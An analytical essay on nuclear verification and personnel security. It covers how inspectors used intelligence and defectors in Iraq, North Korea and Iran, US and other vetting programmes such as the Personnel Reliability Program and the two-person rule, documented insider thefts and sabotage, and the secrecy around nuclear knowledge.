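Kamel's defection in 1995 probably didn't prevent a bomb. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who was a deputy leader of the nuclear inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that inspectors had destroyed most of the nuclear facilities by the end of 1992. The defection gave them a better understanding of the programme. The UN also had few ways of vetting its own staff. Kelley recalls that when UN officials came to interview Kamel, he saw their interpreter and told them to get the man out because "He works for me!"

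In November 2002, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which went further than any earlier rule on access to people. Iraq had to name everyone who worked or had worked on its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Inspectors could interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and could help interviewees and their families leave the country. This was meant to protect witnesses from reprisals. But a scientist who agreed to an interview abroad would be publicly marked as a possible informer and might leave relatives behind. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, said that they would not abduct anybody and were not a defection agency. The inspectors had taken nobody abroad by the time of the American-led invasion in March 2003.

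Interviews are much easier when the government wants them to succeed. After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its six bombs, it gave the IAEA a list of the people involved and let inspectors question former managers and workers. According to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the inspectors also recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output from its old records, and the result matched the declared stock of highly enriched uranium to within 25 kg, or about 5 percent. The agency concluded from the interviews and records that it had no evidence of a hidden stock.

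### What changed after Iraq

Until 1991, the agency had a policy of refusing intelligence. That year, its secretariat told the governing board that it would use published information and whatever member states collected through their own "national means", which include spies and satellites.

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took samples at the plant. Part of any plutonium from a reactor slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. The United States then supplied satellite pictures of what appeared to be two disguised waste stores, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection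 of them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

In that case, a laboratory found the discrepancy and a satellite took the pictures, so no informant was needed. But the inspectors never got into the waste stores. Kelley thinks the agency has in practice forfeited its right to special inspections, because demanding one can provoke a major crisis. He says the agency prefers "transparency visits", which both sides can call voluntary.

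The next reform was the additional protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must tell the agency about its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other buildings on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and ask for access to places the state has not declared. They can also take environmental samples there, such as surface wipes.

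The IAEA has argued that with these powers in 1991 it could have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because inspectors were already visiting the site and could have asked to see its other buildings. Tarmiya would have been harder because it was not a declared nuclear site, so somebody would first have had to give the agency a reason to ask about it.

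The protocol and the sampling are ways of watching places. The protocol does not let inspectors compel a scientist to talk, and a wipe from a wall shows what passed through a room but not who was there. Accepting intelligence gave the agency a way to watch people, because it could use what others learned from agents, telephone intercepts and defectors without running such operations itself.

The last reform combined all of this in an evaluation of each "state as a whole", and the agency wrote the first one in 1995. It now assigns a group of staff to every state with a safeguards agreement. The group looks for inconsistencies among the state's own reports, the inspectors' findings, and outside information such as scientific papers, patents, trade data, commercial satellite pictures and tips from other governments. For example, if a state's scientists publish on a process that the state has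 not declared, the group may ask the state to explain.

Most safeguards work, by volume, is still bookkeeping. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) counts about 700,000 accounting entries a year and describes information from third parties as a very small part of the total. That information is more important than its volume suggests, though, because inspectors can learn where to go from a single tip.

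### Natanz, Fordow and the Iranian archive

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, said at a Washington press conference that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group wrongly described Natanz as a reactor fuel plant. Analysts later used satellite pictures to identify it as an enrichment plant, and inspectors who visited in February 2003 found that Iran had designed it for about 50,000 centrifuges. American intelligence agencies reportedly already knew about the site, and some accounts say that Israel passed the information to the exiles. The exiles' original source has never become public.

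Iran said it had not yet been required to declare Natanz because it had put no uranium there. Environmental sampling then exposed more than the exiles had. Iran had refitted a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium it had not reported.

Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, became public in September 2009. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran told the agency about the plant in a short letter on 21 September, and four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been following it for years. American officials said Iran had written only because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. The three governments did not say how they found it, so outsiders cannot tell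 how much they relied on agents and how much on satellites or intercepts.

In 2005, the United States gave the agency more than a thousand pages of documents, apparently copied from an Iranian computer, about work on a missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The agency did not have permission to give Iran copies of much of this material, which made it hard for Iran to answer in detail, even if it had wanted to.

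In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took roughly 55,000 pages and a similar volume of computer files on Iran's weapons work before 2004. This material supported much of the earlier evidence, named people and their jobs, and pointed to places inspectors had not visited. FDD (2019) urged the agency to investigate further and make Iran hand over the documents Israel had left behind.

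Iran disputed the archive as well, but inspectors could test some of its contents. After months of refusal, Iran let them into two sites in 2020, and samples taken there contained particles of man-made uranium. In May 2025, the agency concluded that Iran had run a secret, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had used undeclared material in it. The archive gave inspectors more detail and new places to look, but these mostly concerned work that was fifteen years old when Israel took the archive.

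The agency had much less success with the people named in the papers. For years, it asked to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who Western governments believed had led the weapons work. Iran refused each time, and the agency had no power to insist. Iran also accused it of leaking scientists' names to the country's enemies, a charge that carried more weight in Iran once assassins began killing those scientists.

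The United States has also appealed to informants directly. On 6 November 2026, the State Department announced a reward of up to $20 million, which may come with relocation abroad. The Jerusalem Post's *US offers reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran* reports that the offer covers information on facilities, equipment and staff, "such as those in the scientific community", and on the movements of any of these. People can send tips through encrypted services. The programme that runs the offer has paid over $250 million to more than 125 people since 1984, mostly for help against other threats.

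The reward offer covers much more than missing uranium, since a neighbour could try to claim the money by reporting where a physicist goes each morning. It is far narrower than mass monitoring because it concerns only people in one country's programme. But its wording covers a profession as well as particular suspects, and the scientists have no say in it.

### Errors and the complaint about neutrality

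Inspectors also followed intelligence to the wrong places. In Iraq, the team heard rumours that a dam near Mosul was a cover for nuclear construction and brought in an American dam engineer, who found nothing suspicious. French military divers searched the Tigris for pipes that might cool a reactor under a housing estate, but there were none. These mistakes wasted time and money but did little other harm.

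The mistakes of 2002–03 were much more serious. The American and British governments said that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, citing reports that it had sought uranium from Niger and bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council in March 2003 that the Niger documents were not authentic. According to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, he also reported no indication that Iraq had resumed nuclear work in the buildings he had been asked about or tried to import aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and nobody has since found a revived programme.

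Inspectors also took papers about enriching uranium with lasers from a scientist's home that January, but the Iraq Inquiry records that the papers changed none of the agency's conclusions. Kelley says that much of what governments passed on in 2002 was ten-year-old suspicions, which the inspectors had resolved long before. His team believed that the Americans who knew Iraq well had moved to other work after 1998, and that inexperienced replacements were reusing their predecessors' files.

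Technical evidence can mislead too. The agency accused Iraq of secret work on the basis of some environmental samples that its own staff had contaminated, and it later adopted strict procedures to prevent this. Still, an inspector can repeat a measurement, while a tip from a source whose name he may not know is harder to check unless it leads to a place he can visit.

The other complaint is that intelligence makes the inspectors partisan, and the inspections in Iraq gave critics plenty of evidence. Kelley describes early teams in which most of the weapons experts came from the American intelligence community, briefings by Western intelligence officers in Bahrain before each mission, and findings that went routinely to the five permanent members of the Security Council. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the UN's inspection body, which worked alongside the IAEA,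 to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and the charge was partly true, though Iraq had often used it to avoid awkward questions.

In 2013 and 2014, several governments, notably Russia, questioned how the agency used outside information to evaluate states. The agency replied that it checks every item before acting on it, compares it with everything else it knows, and always starts by raising the matter with the state concerned. It acknowledged that some tips had proved credible and others had not. It also said that the evaluations gave it no new legal rights and that its conclusions remained its own.

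This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a foreign intelligence service could dictate the agency's findings, and the agency's rejection of the Niger documents is good evidence for it. It is less convincing on how the agency chooses whom to investigate. Governments with large intelligence services decide which tips to share, and they are unlikely to offer any about themselves or their allies, so even an honest inspector who follows up every tip will spend most of his time on their enemies.

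### How much depended on people

The order in which information arrived gives a rough idea of how far the inspectors depended on human sources:

| Case | First known lead | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons, 1991 | A defector and aerial photographs, within weeks of each other | Power supply at Tarmiya; photographs of the magnets |
| North Korea's plutonium, 1992 | Samples from the plant | Satellite pictures of suspected waste stores |
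| Natanz, 2002 | An exile group's press conference | Satellite pictures; particles at a related workshop |
| Syria's secret reactor, 2007 | A puzzling building in satellite pictures | Photographs from inside; later, uranium particles |
| Fordow, 2009 | Western intelligence, sources undisclosed | Inspectors' visit after Iran's letter |
| Iran's past weapons work | Leaked and stolen documents | Uranium particles at undeclared sites |

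People supplied or shaped the lead in most of these cases, but the sample is small and may be biased, because governments hide their sources and the table omits secret programmes that nobody has found. Measurement clearly succeeded in North Korea, but at a plant that inspectors could already enter. In Syria, American officials said they had noticed the building from above but could identify it as a reactor only once they had photographs of the interior, which someone must have taken.

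Fordow is probably the best evidence that watching people, or at least secret intelligence of some kind, made a practical difference. Without that intelligence, Iran might have finished the plant and run it unobserved while the accounts at Natanz balanced. The exiles' disclosure of Natanz mainly gained time, since Iran would eventually have had to declare the plant or break its agreement more plainly. In Iraq, neither the inspectors nor the spies had stopped the programme before a war did.

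How easily a plant can be detected depends heavily on its type. The National Research Council calculated that a reactor making enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year would give off 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared satellites could detect. A centrifuge plant of equal output would need about 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of electricity, much like many large commercial buildings. A finished stock of weapons is even harder to find, because hundreds could fit in a building the size of a house. The Council thought the surest way to find such a stock was a leak from someone who knew about it.

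Satellites can watch a site closely once somebody has pointed it out, but The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* says it is difficult to search a country as large as Iran without a lead. In MIT News' *Explained*, Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, proposes spreading small solar-powered boxes around a country to detect a dust that forms when uranium gas leaks from an enrichment plant. Weather records could then help trace the dust back to a few city blocks, where inspectors would ask to look inside. Detectors that were sensitive and cheap enough did not exist when he described the idea, and a careful state might prevent the leaks. In *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, Kemp expected that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods, and he has said that traditional intelligence provided the most powerful insights into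 Iran's programme.

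## Vetting the people who handle weapons and fissile material

International inspectors leave preventing employee theft to national governments, which rely heavily on vetting. A theft in Russia shows why bookkeeping alone is not enough.

In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. He took it home in some two dozen small amounts over several months and kept it on his balcony. Luch expected to lose a little uranium in processing, and Smirnov knew how much his superiors would write off. He worked carefully enough to lose less than that and kept the difference. If a plant writes off up to 3 percent and a technician loses only 2, he can take 1 kg out of every 100 kg he handles without the accounts showing an unexplained loss.

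Nobody at Luch noticed the theft. The police caught Smirnov by accident that October at the Podolsk railway station, where he was with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries. He was on his way to Moscow to find a buyer. He had only about a twentieth of the IAEA's significant quantity, but Luch's material accounting would not have stopped him from stealing more.

It is less clear that a background check would have stopped Smirnov. He had worked at Luch for many years, and his motive was that inflation had eroded his salary, as it had for nearly everyone there. A colleague working beside him might have deterred him, and so might a radiation detector at the gate, which the plant lacked. The plant's uranium accounting certainly needed other safeguards to support it, but better guarding of the uranium could have provided some of that support.

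The IAEA warned about insider thieves in a 2008 guide, which Schouten (2019) quotes at length in *NC3 Insider Threats*. An insider is someone with authorised access who could misuse it. He can use his knowledge and authority to get round material accounting as well as locks and guards, and he can choose the easiest target and the best moment.

### One officer's way through the programme

The United States has published more about its vetting of nuclear staff than most countries have. In 1958, Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, which worked for the Air Force, studied how an accident or a disturbed individual might set off a nuclear weapon, and recommended better screening of those who handled weapons. Over the next few years the armed services introduced reliability screening, which became the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The current rules are in the Department of Defense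 manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in 2022.

The vetting programme has two grades of post, "critical" and the lower "controlled". Officers on crews that launch land-based missiles hold critical posts because they could help to launch a weapon. Technicians who have access to a weapon and know how to tamper with it also hold critical posts. Armed guards and crane operators usually hold controlled posts, as do people who could divert a large amount of fissile material on their own. Cooks and clerks without access are outside the programme. Commanders must keep the number of posts to a minimum and review it every year.

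Investigators first check the lieutenant's background to the standard for a Top Secret clearance. The investigation must normally be less than five years old, and they repeat it every five years. A clearance would let her see secrets but would not, by itself, let her near a weapon.

A medical officer trained for the programme then reviews her health records, including those of any mental health treatment. If the records are inadequate, he evaluates her himself and calls in a mental health specialist if he thinks one is needed. She also takes a drug test.

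Her certifying official, usually her commander, reads her personnel file and interviews her in person. He must decide whether she is dependable, alert, emotionally stable and loyal to the United States, and whether she has a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Unpaid debts and unexplained wealth count against her. He may excuse debts that came from a divorce or a medical emergency, and may give an old offence less weight than a recent one. The manual leaves the decision to his "overall common sense judgment" rather than to a score.

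If time is short, an official can provisionally certify a worker before her investigation is finished, provided she has a recent enough earlier clearance. The guards at the entrance can then see on her pass that her certification is provisional.

People certified to work with nuclear weapons are checked for as long as they hold the post. Their commanders must see them often enough to judge their behaviour, and consider their conduct both on and off duty. They must consent to officials checking their medical, police and employment records and their credit reports. They must also report anything that might affect their own reliability or that of their colleagues. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) also requires a drug test every calendar year. Staff in certain posts that deal with launch codes and orders face random lie-detector examinations.

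If the police stop someone with nuclear duties for drunk driving, their commander must at least suspend them from those duties while investigating. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the commander can extend it to a year. Suspected suicidal behaviour also requires suspension until a mental health assessment is complete.

If the commander decides that a certified worker no longer meets the standard, he begins decertification, the formal removal of her certificate. He has 15 working days to give her the reasons in writing, and a more senior official then has another 15 to review the case. If that official agrees, the removal goes on her permanent record. The commander must decertify her for some findings, such as drug dealing, a severe drug disorder, or any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. She can return if the cause has gone. After alcohol treatment, for example, she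 must complete a year of aftercare and pass the screening again.

The mandatory grounds also include the commander's "loss of confidence." In practice, this lets him remove almost anyone he doubts, subject to the review. That power makes the system flexible, but it also makes its fairness depend heavily on him.

The lieutenant signed forms consenting to the vetting, although a serving officer may find it awkward to refuse an assignment. Some of her friends and relatives will come up in the investigation without having agreed to it.

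### The two-person rule

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical equipment. Both people must be authorised, and each must know enough to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Summary Report* (2019) on a workshop about nuclear weapons safety lists the rule for launch crews and the reliability programmes as administrative safeguards, separate from guards and from the engineering of the weapon.

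Vetting people and watching them at work support each other. Under the Department of Defense manual, commanders may not pair two people with only provisional certificates. Someone without a certificate can work near a weapon if certified staff watch closely enough to detect tampering.

Abrams (1991) explained in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that the Air Force required four officers in two separate underground control centres to each decide to launch a land-based missile. Officers in any other centre of the squadron could send a command to stop the launch. Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, thought an unauthorised launch from these silos unlikely. He worried more about short-range weapons and about submarines, whose missiles then had no electronic locks requiring a code from outside.

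The two-person rule gives strong protection if people go wrong independently. If one certified person in a thousand would misuse a weapon, two chosen at random would both be willing in only about one pairing in a million. But a dishonest employee may look for a partner, and colleagues who work long shifts together get to know who might agree. A 1990 RAND study, which Schouten summarises, examined 62 insider crimes in other industries because nuclear cases were scarce. Some of the criminals had worked with other insiders, and 92 percent of those had acted for money.

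Dumas (2001) makes a related objection, that giving a task to a group does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice. Boredom and routine affect both members of a crew. Chatham House, a British think tank, mentions a case reported in 2013 in which an American officer slept with a door open, against the rules.

Even so, the rule has an advantage over the rest of the programme because it requires watching people only while they handle something dangerous, and nobody needs to read their bank statements. It might have hindered Smirnov even if nobody knew he was short of money.

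### The Energy Department's programme

The Department of Energy, which builds American nuclear weapons and holds much of the fissile material, has its own scheme. It formed the scheme in 2004 by merging two earlier programmes that had become too similar to justify the cost of running both. The rules are in *Human Reliability Program* (2004), which the department has amended several times since.

The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people with access to the largest and most sensitive quantities of fissile material, people who work on nuclear explosives, and people who know the weak points in the protection of shipments. They must be recertified every year, after a supervisor reviews their conduct, a doctor examines them, a manager weighs the results, and a security specialist checks their file. They take a psychological test when they enter the program and at least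 every third year after that, and a psychologist interviews them in the years between.

They also face random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year and must report within two hours of being called. Anyone with a breath alcohol reading of 0.02 percent or more is sent home for at least 24 hours. Those who work on nuclear explosives may not drink in the eight hours before a shift. An employee who has been on sick leave for five working days must see the programme's doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties.

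The Energy Department's medical regime is more regular than the military's. In the 1980s, Abrams recommended that a physician examine every candidate for the PRP and that all candidates take standardised psychological tests. The military manual still does not require either for everyone. The two programmes also differ on hallucinogens. An Energy Department employee who took LSD six years ago can qualify if he has had no flashbacks, but the military rules would exclude him.

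Managers at the Energy Department must ask whether a post needs to be in the programme. If better locks, barriers or procedures would remove the risk, they must adopt those where feasible. So guarding the material better can, to some extent, replace watching the staff.

### How many people failed

Abrams obtained the Pentagon's annual figures for 1975 to 1990. At three-year intervals, they were:

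| Year | People in the programme | Decertified during the year | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3 |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0 |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8 |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7 |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9 |

The programme shrank by almost half. A Pentagon official told Abrams that the likely reasons were fewer weapons, fewer storage sites, and automatic alarms that replaced guards. Over the sixteen years, commanders removed about 66,000 people: 30 percent for drug abuse; 20 percent for unreliable mental, physical or character traits; 16 percent for courts martial, convictions or contempt for authority; 15 percent for poor attitude; 11 percent for alcohol abuse; and 8 percent for negligence.

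Each service still sends the Pentagon these statistics every February. The Pentagon does not appear to publish them routinely, so it is hard to tell whether the rate has changed since 1990.

Abrams attributed the fall in removals mainly to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. In surveys, the share of military personnel who had used drugs in the past month fell from 27 percent in 1980 to about 14 percent in 1985. Earlier surveys had found similar rates among soldiers and civilians, but by 1985 the rate among civilians aged 18 to 25 was about twice that of soldiers the same age. This is fairly good evidence that checking people changed their behaviour, though some of the difference may have come from drug users leaving or never enlisting.

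Commanders removed 1,900 people from the nuclear forces in 1990. Abrams concluded that at least that many unstable people were in the forces at any one time, but the number depends on how long each stayed before somebody noticed. He would be right if it took a year on average, but if it took a month, there would have been about 160 at a time, plus an unknown number whom nobody ever noticed. And many of those removed had a bad attitude or a conviction, which is not the same as being unstable.

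The categories also reveal little about theft. A drunk technician is a safety problem whether or not he would ever sell uranium, and the programme seems to have dealt mostly with problems of this kind. It may have removed some debtors and drug users who would later have become thieves, but nobody can know how many.

### People the programme missed

Within a year, four men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State committed acts of extreme violence. All four had been certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, and Abrams used their cases to show how much the screening could miss.

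Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old marine, shot himself in a guard tower at the weapons facility in January 1989. For weeks he had talked about suicide, pierced his arms with a needle, and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. In July, Tommy Metcalf, who helped operate the missiles on the submarine Alaska, suffocated an elderly couple in their home. In August, police arrested William Pawlyk, a reserve commander who had led a submarine group at Bangor, for stabbing a man and a woman to death. In January 1990, according to the official account, Shyam Drizpaul, a missile technician on another submarine, shot dead two shipmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this and said Drizpaul was himself murdered.

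None of these acts involved a nuclear weapon. Navy investigators found that people knew Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and said he was a trained assassin, but his superiors had heard none of this. Jelly's fellow marines had not reported him either. The Navy found no fault with the screening of Metcalf, and it may have been right, since some people give no useful warning.

The Pentagon revised its rules after these cases. The GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), an audit for Congress, lists planned changes, including training for the programme's monitors, more specific criteria, more emphasis on reports by colleagues, and periodic reinvestigation.

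Reports by colleagues failed in a different way in the missile force two decades later. In January 2014, investigators looking into drug use among launch officers found that crews had been cheating on tests of their knowledge of the weapons. Common Dreams (2014) reported 34 suspensions. The number under investigation later rose to about a hundred, most of them at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and nine commanders there lost their posts. These officers had a duty to report one another, but when much of a unit is cheating, the people who know most about it also have the most to lose by reporting it.

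In 2015 and 2016, a group of airmen who guarded missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming used LSD and other drugs off duty. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the Air Force had disciplined fourteen airmen and that courts-martial had convicted six of using or distributing LSD. Routine drug tests did not cover LSD at the time. Investigators uncovered the group after one member made a mistake on social media.

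More checking does not always help. Two reviews ordered by the Secretary of Defense in 2014 found that the reliability programmes were too complicated, and that inspections were so frequent and intrusive that units concentrated on passing them. The GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that the Air Force then centralised some of the paperwork and put its guards under a separate standard, which it also uses to decide who may carry a gun.

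Commanders also have a conflict of interest. Abrams noted that a commander who enforces the rules strictly may lose people he needs, and that some short-staffed commanders had used mentally unstable people for brief assignments.

### Fear of asking for help

Someone who may lose a certificate by admitting to depression has a reason to hide it. The medical officer must tell the commander about any diagnosis or treatment that might affect reliability, and colleagues will notice when someone stops going on duty. The worst outcome for the programme is that fear of these consequences leads an ill person to stay at work untreated.

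Direct evidence of how often nuclear staff avoid seeking help for fear of harming their careers is hard to find, but there is better evidence for soldiers in general. In a 2004 study of American soldiers and marines, Charles Hoge and colleagues found that about half of those who showed signs of a mental disorder thought that seeking help would harm their careers. People in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) have a more concrete reason for this fear, because treatment can lead to suspension from nuclear duties.

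The rules partly address this problem. Under the Department of Defense manual, a commander can count past treatment in someone's favour if a specialist thinks the condition is under control. A victim of sexual assault can report it confidentially, and the medical officer can then recommend a suspension without telling the commander why. At the Energy Department, a temporary removal is not in itself a reason to cut anyone's pay. These protections probably help, but they cannot remove the conflict, because a programme that never acted on what people told their doctors would miss some of the cases it was set up to find.

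### What is known about insiders

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two scholars of nuclear security, published *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* in 2014. According to Schouten, they found that insiders had carried out every theft of nuclear material, alone or with outsiders. This holds only for thefts whose circumstances are known, since police have seized some material without ever learning who stole it. The pattern means that guards who watch only for intruders miss much of the danger.

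Bunn and Sagan warned managers not to assume that background checks solve the problem. People change after they are hired, colleagues explain away warning signs, and staff ignore rules that slow them down. They collected cases of disasters, including some from outside the nuclear industry, so their work shows how protection fails but not how often.

On 5 August 2014, a saboteur, almost certainly someone with authorised access, opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the turbine. The turbine overheated and was wrecked. It is outside the nuclear part of the plant, so no radiation was released, but the reactor stood idle for more than four months and the damage cost over $100 million. Investigators have not publicly identified the saboteur.

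The inquiry drew attention to Ilyass Boughalab, a former worker at Doel who had passed a security check and had access to sensitive parts of the plant. He left in 2012 to fight with jihadists in Syria and reportedly died there before the sabotage, so he was not the culprit. But he had evidently either hidden his views from the original check or changed after it. After the sabotage, the operator installed more cameras and forbade staff to enter some areas alone, which did not require knowing which employee to suspect.

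Nuclear material accounting did not help at Doel because no material was missing. An employee with a grudge can do a lot of damage without stealing anything, and Bunn and Sagan attributed many known sabotage cases to disgruntled workers.

Screeners have difficulty knowing in advance what to look for, because a system designed around past offenders may miss future ones with different motives. In the RAND study, money was the motive in 85 percent of crimes in which insiders conspired with outsiders and in 68 percent of those by people acting alone, which supports checks on debts. Among spies, though, motives have changed. Schouten cites a Pentagon study of American spies in which 74 percent of those in the 1980s had spied only for money, compared with 7 percent between 1990 and 2007, when divided loyalties were the most common motive.

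*The Threat from Within* (Nair, Pluff and McAllister, 2023) argues that the present American system developed around foreign enemies and, after 2001, jihadists, and has been slow to recognise extremists at home, particularly white supremacists who hope to bring about the collapse of society. The concern is reasonable, but an employer who asks about political beliefs will also question many people who hold unusual opinions and would never harm anyone. These false alarms are one of the main drawbacks of screening.

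A study of 49 cases of computer sabotage, which Schouten also cites, found that managers or co-workers had seen worrying behaviour beforehand in 97 percent of them. Because the researchers began with people who had turned out to be saboteurs, the figure doesn't show how often such behaviour leads to sabotage. Many honest employees also lose their temper or fall out with their managers. Other research he describes found that people are less likely to speak up about a senior colleague, or when they doubt that their report will stay confidential.

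There is some evidence that vetting and secrecy deter outsiders. Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Hoelstad Dæhli, who studied terrorist threats to nuclear sites, thought the difficulty of recruiting insiders had deterred terrorists.

### Other countries and the international rules

Nuclear states have vetted their staff in different ways. Abrams described what outsiders knew of these methods in 1991. France gave nuclear personnel a security investigation, a physical examination and a written psychological test, and re-examined them twice a year. China cared most about political reliability and tended to recruit from the countryside, where people were more orthodox. The Soviet Union filled most sensitive posts with ethnic Russians, who were barely half the population. As far as Abrams could discover, Britain had no screening beyond what it used for its armed forces in general.

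Pakistan began a reliability programme in the 2000s, modelled partly on the American one. The Strategic Plans Division, the military body that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, runs it. Pakistani officials say that several intelligence agencies investigate candidates, including their families, finances and religious views, and repeat the checks. Outsiders cannot verify how well this works.

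In 2011 Mumtaz Qadri, a police bodyguard, shot dead Salman Taseer, the governor of Punjab, in Islamabad because Taseer had criticised the blasphemy laws. The murder raised doubts about Pakistani vetting more generally, because police officials had reportedly judged Qadri a security risk some years before, yet he was still assigned to protect the governor. Qadri was not a member of the nuclear forces, whose standards may be much higher, but the nuclear programme's investigators also have to tell ordinary piety from a willingness to kill.

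Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, points out that no country has ever had an unauthorised launch or an accidental nuclear detonation, despite many close calls. This record doesn't show that vetting was responsible. Britain shares it, apparently without a special vetting programme for most of the Cold War, and every nuclear state also relied on guards, locks and divided control. These events are so rare that a few decades without one cannot show which safeguard mattered. The case for vetting is stronger for theft, because there are thieves to study, though even there a second person in the room may prevent more thefts than a background check.

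International rules leave most vetting to governments. In its recommendations on protecting nuclear material, last revised in 2011, the IAEA advises each state to decide which jobs require a trustworthiness check and how to conduct it. Checks should be stricter for more sensitive access and respect the state's own privacy laws. The IAEA also suggests that workers in the most sensitive areas observe one another, for instance under a two-person rule. The recommendations bind a state only if it adopts them in its own law or agrees to them in a contract, such as one for nuclear fuel.

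Under the Department of Defense manual, any NATO ally whose personnel have access to American nuclear weapons must run a programme equivalent to the US Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The IAEA cannot impose such a requirement. It sends experts to review a country's nuclear security only when the government invites them, and the government decides whether to publish their findings.

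## Controlling nuclear knowledge and the scientists who carry it

A technician still knows what she has learned after a commander takes her off nuclear duty, so governments have tried to control nuclear knowledge as well as nuclear material. They began by making that knowledge secret, and after the Soviet Union collapsed they also paid scientists to stay in their home countries.

### Secret from the moment of creation

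Most secret information in the American government is secret because an official decided to classify it, but nuclear information is secret from the start. *Security Classification of Information* explains that Congress kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and called the protected information Restricted Data. The 1954 definition, quoted in *Born secret*, covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy, except data the government has released. A new idea for a bomb is therefore secret as soon as someone has it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

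Anyone who works with the most sensitive Restricted Data must have a Q clearance, which the Department of Energy treats as equivalent to the military's Top Secret, and must need the information for their job. The system was slow from the start. Before the Sandstone bomb tests of 1948, the armed services asked for so many Q clearances that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to set a normal wait of 60 days.

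In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began an experiment that showed how much this secrecy could achieve. It asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public sources (National Security Archive, 2025). They could communicate with their supervisors about the work only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. After about three years, they had a design that would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who helped run the experiment.

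The physicists had used no classified information, but the law made their results secret as soon as they produced them, so they needed Q clearances for their own work. When the government released more of the papers almost sixty years later, it still withheld the list of public books and articles they had read.

The experiment supports Muth's view that hiding the basics of weapon design is futile. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The three in the experiment were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, could use Livermore's computers, and never had to build anything. The experiment's report put the typical cost of a reactor and processing plants for the plutonium at $60 million, and described plutonium as the main expense.

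### Klaus Fuchs and *The Progressive*

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. MI5, the British security service, had reports of his politics, but officials wanted his skills and let him join the British atomic project in 1941. He began spying for the Soviet Union that year. When he moved to the American project at the end of 1943, the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk.

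*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) recounts that Fuchs drove from Los Alamos to Santa Fe in June 1945 and met a courier on a quiet bridge. Fuchs gave the courier a description and a detailed diagram of the type of bomb that the United States would test a few weeks later and then drop on Nagasaki. After the war, Fuchs took a senior post at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, and MI5 reviewed his case and left him there. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by deciphering wartime Soviet telegrams, and he confessed in January 1950.

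Guarding uranium would not have stopped Fuchs, who stole none. Vetting could have stopped him, but it failed more than once even though investigators had the relevant fact in their files. Intercepted messages and a targeted investigation caught him, but only after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. *Reappraising Nuclear Security Strategy* (Lee, 2006) points out that Fuchs was neither unemployed nor poor, so a check on his finances would have found nothing. A stricter political test would have excluded him, but it would probably also have excluded Oppenheimer, whom the US Army cleared in 1943 despite his communist friends and relatives.

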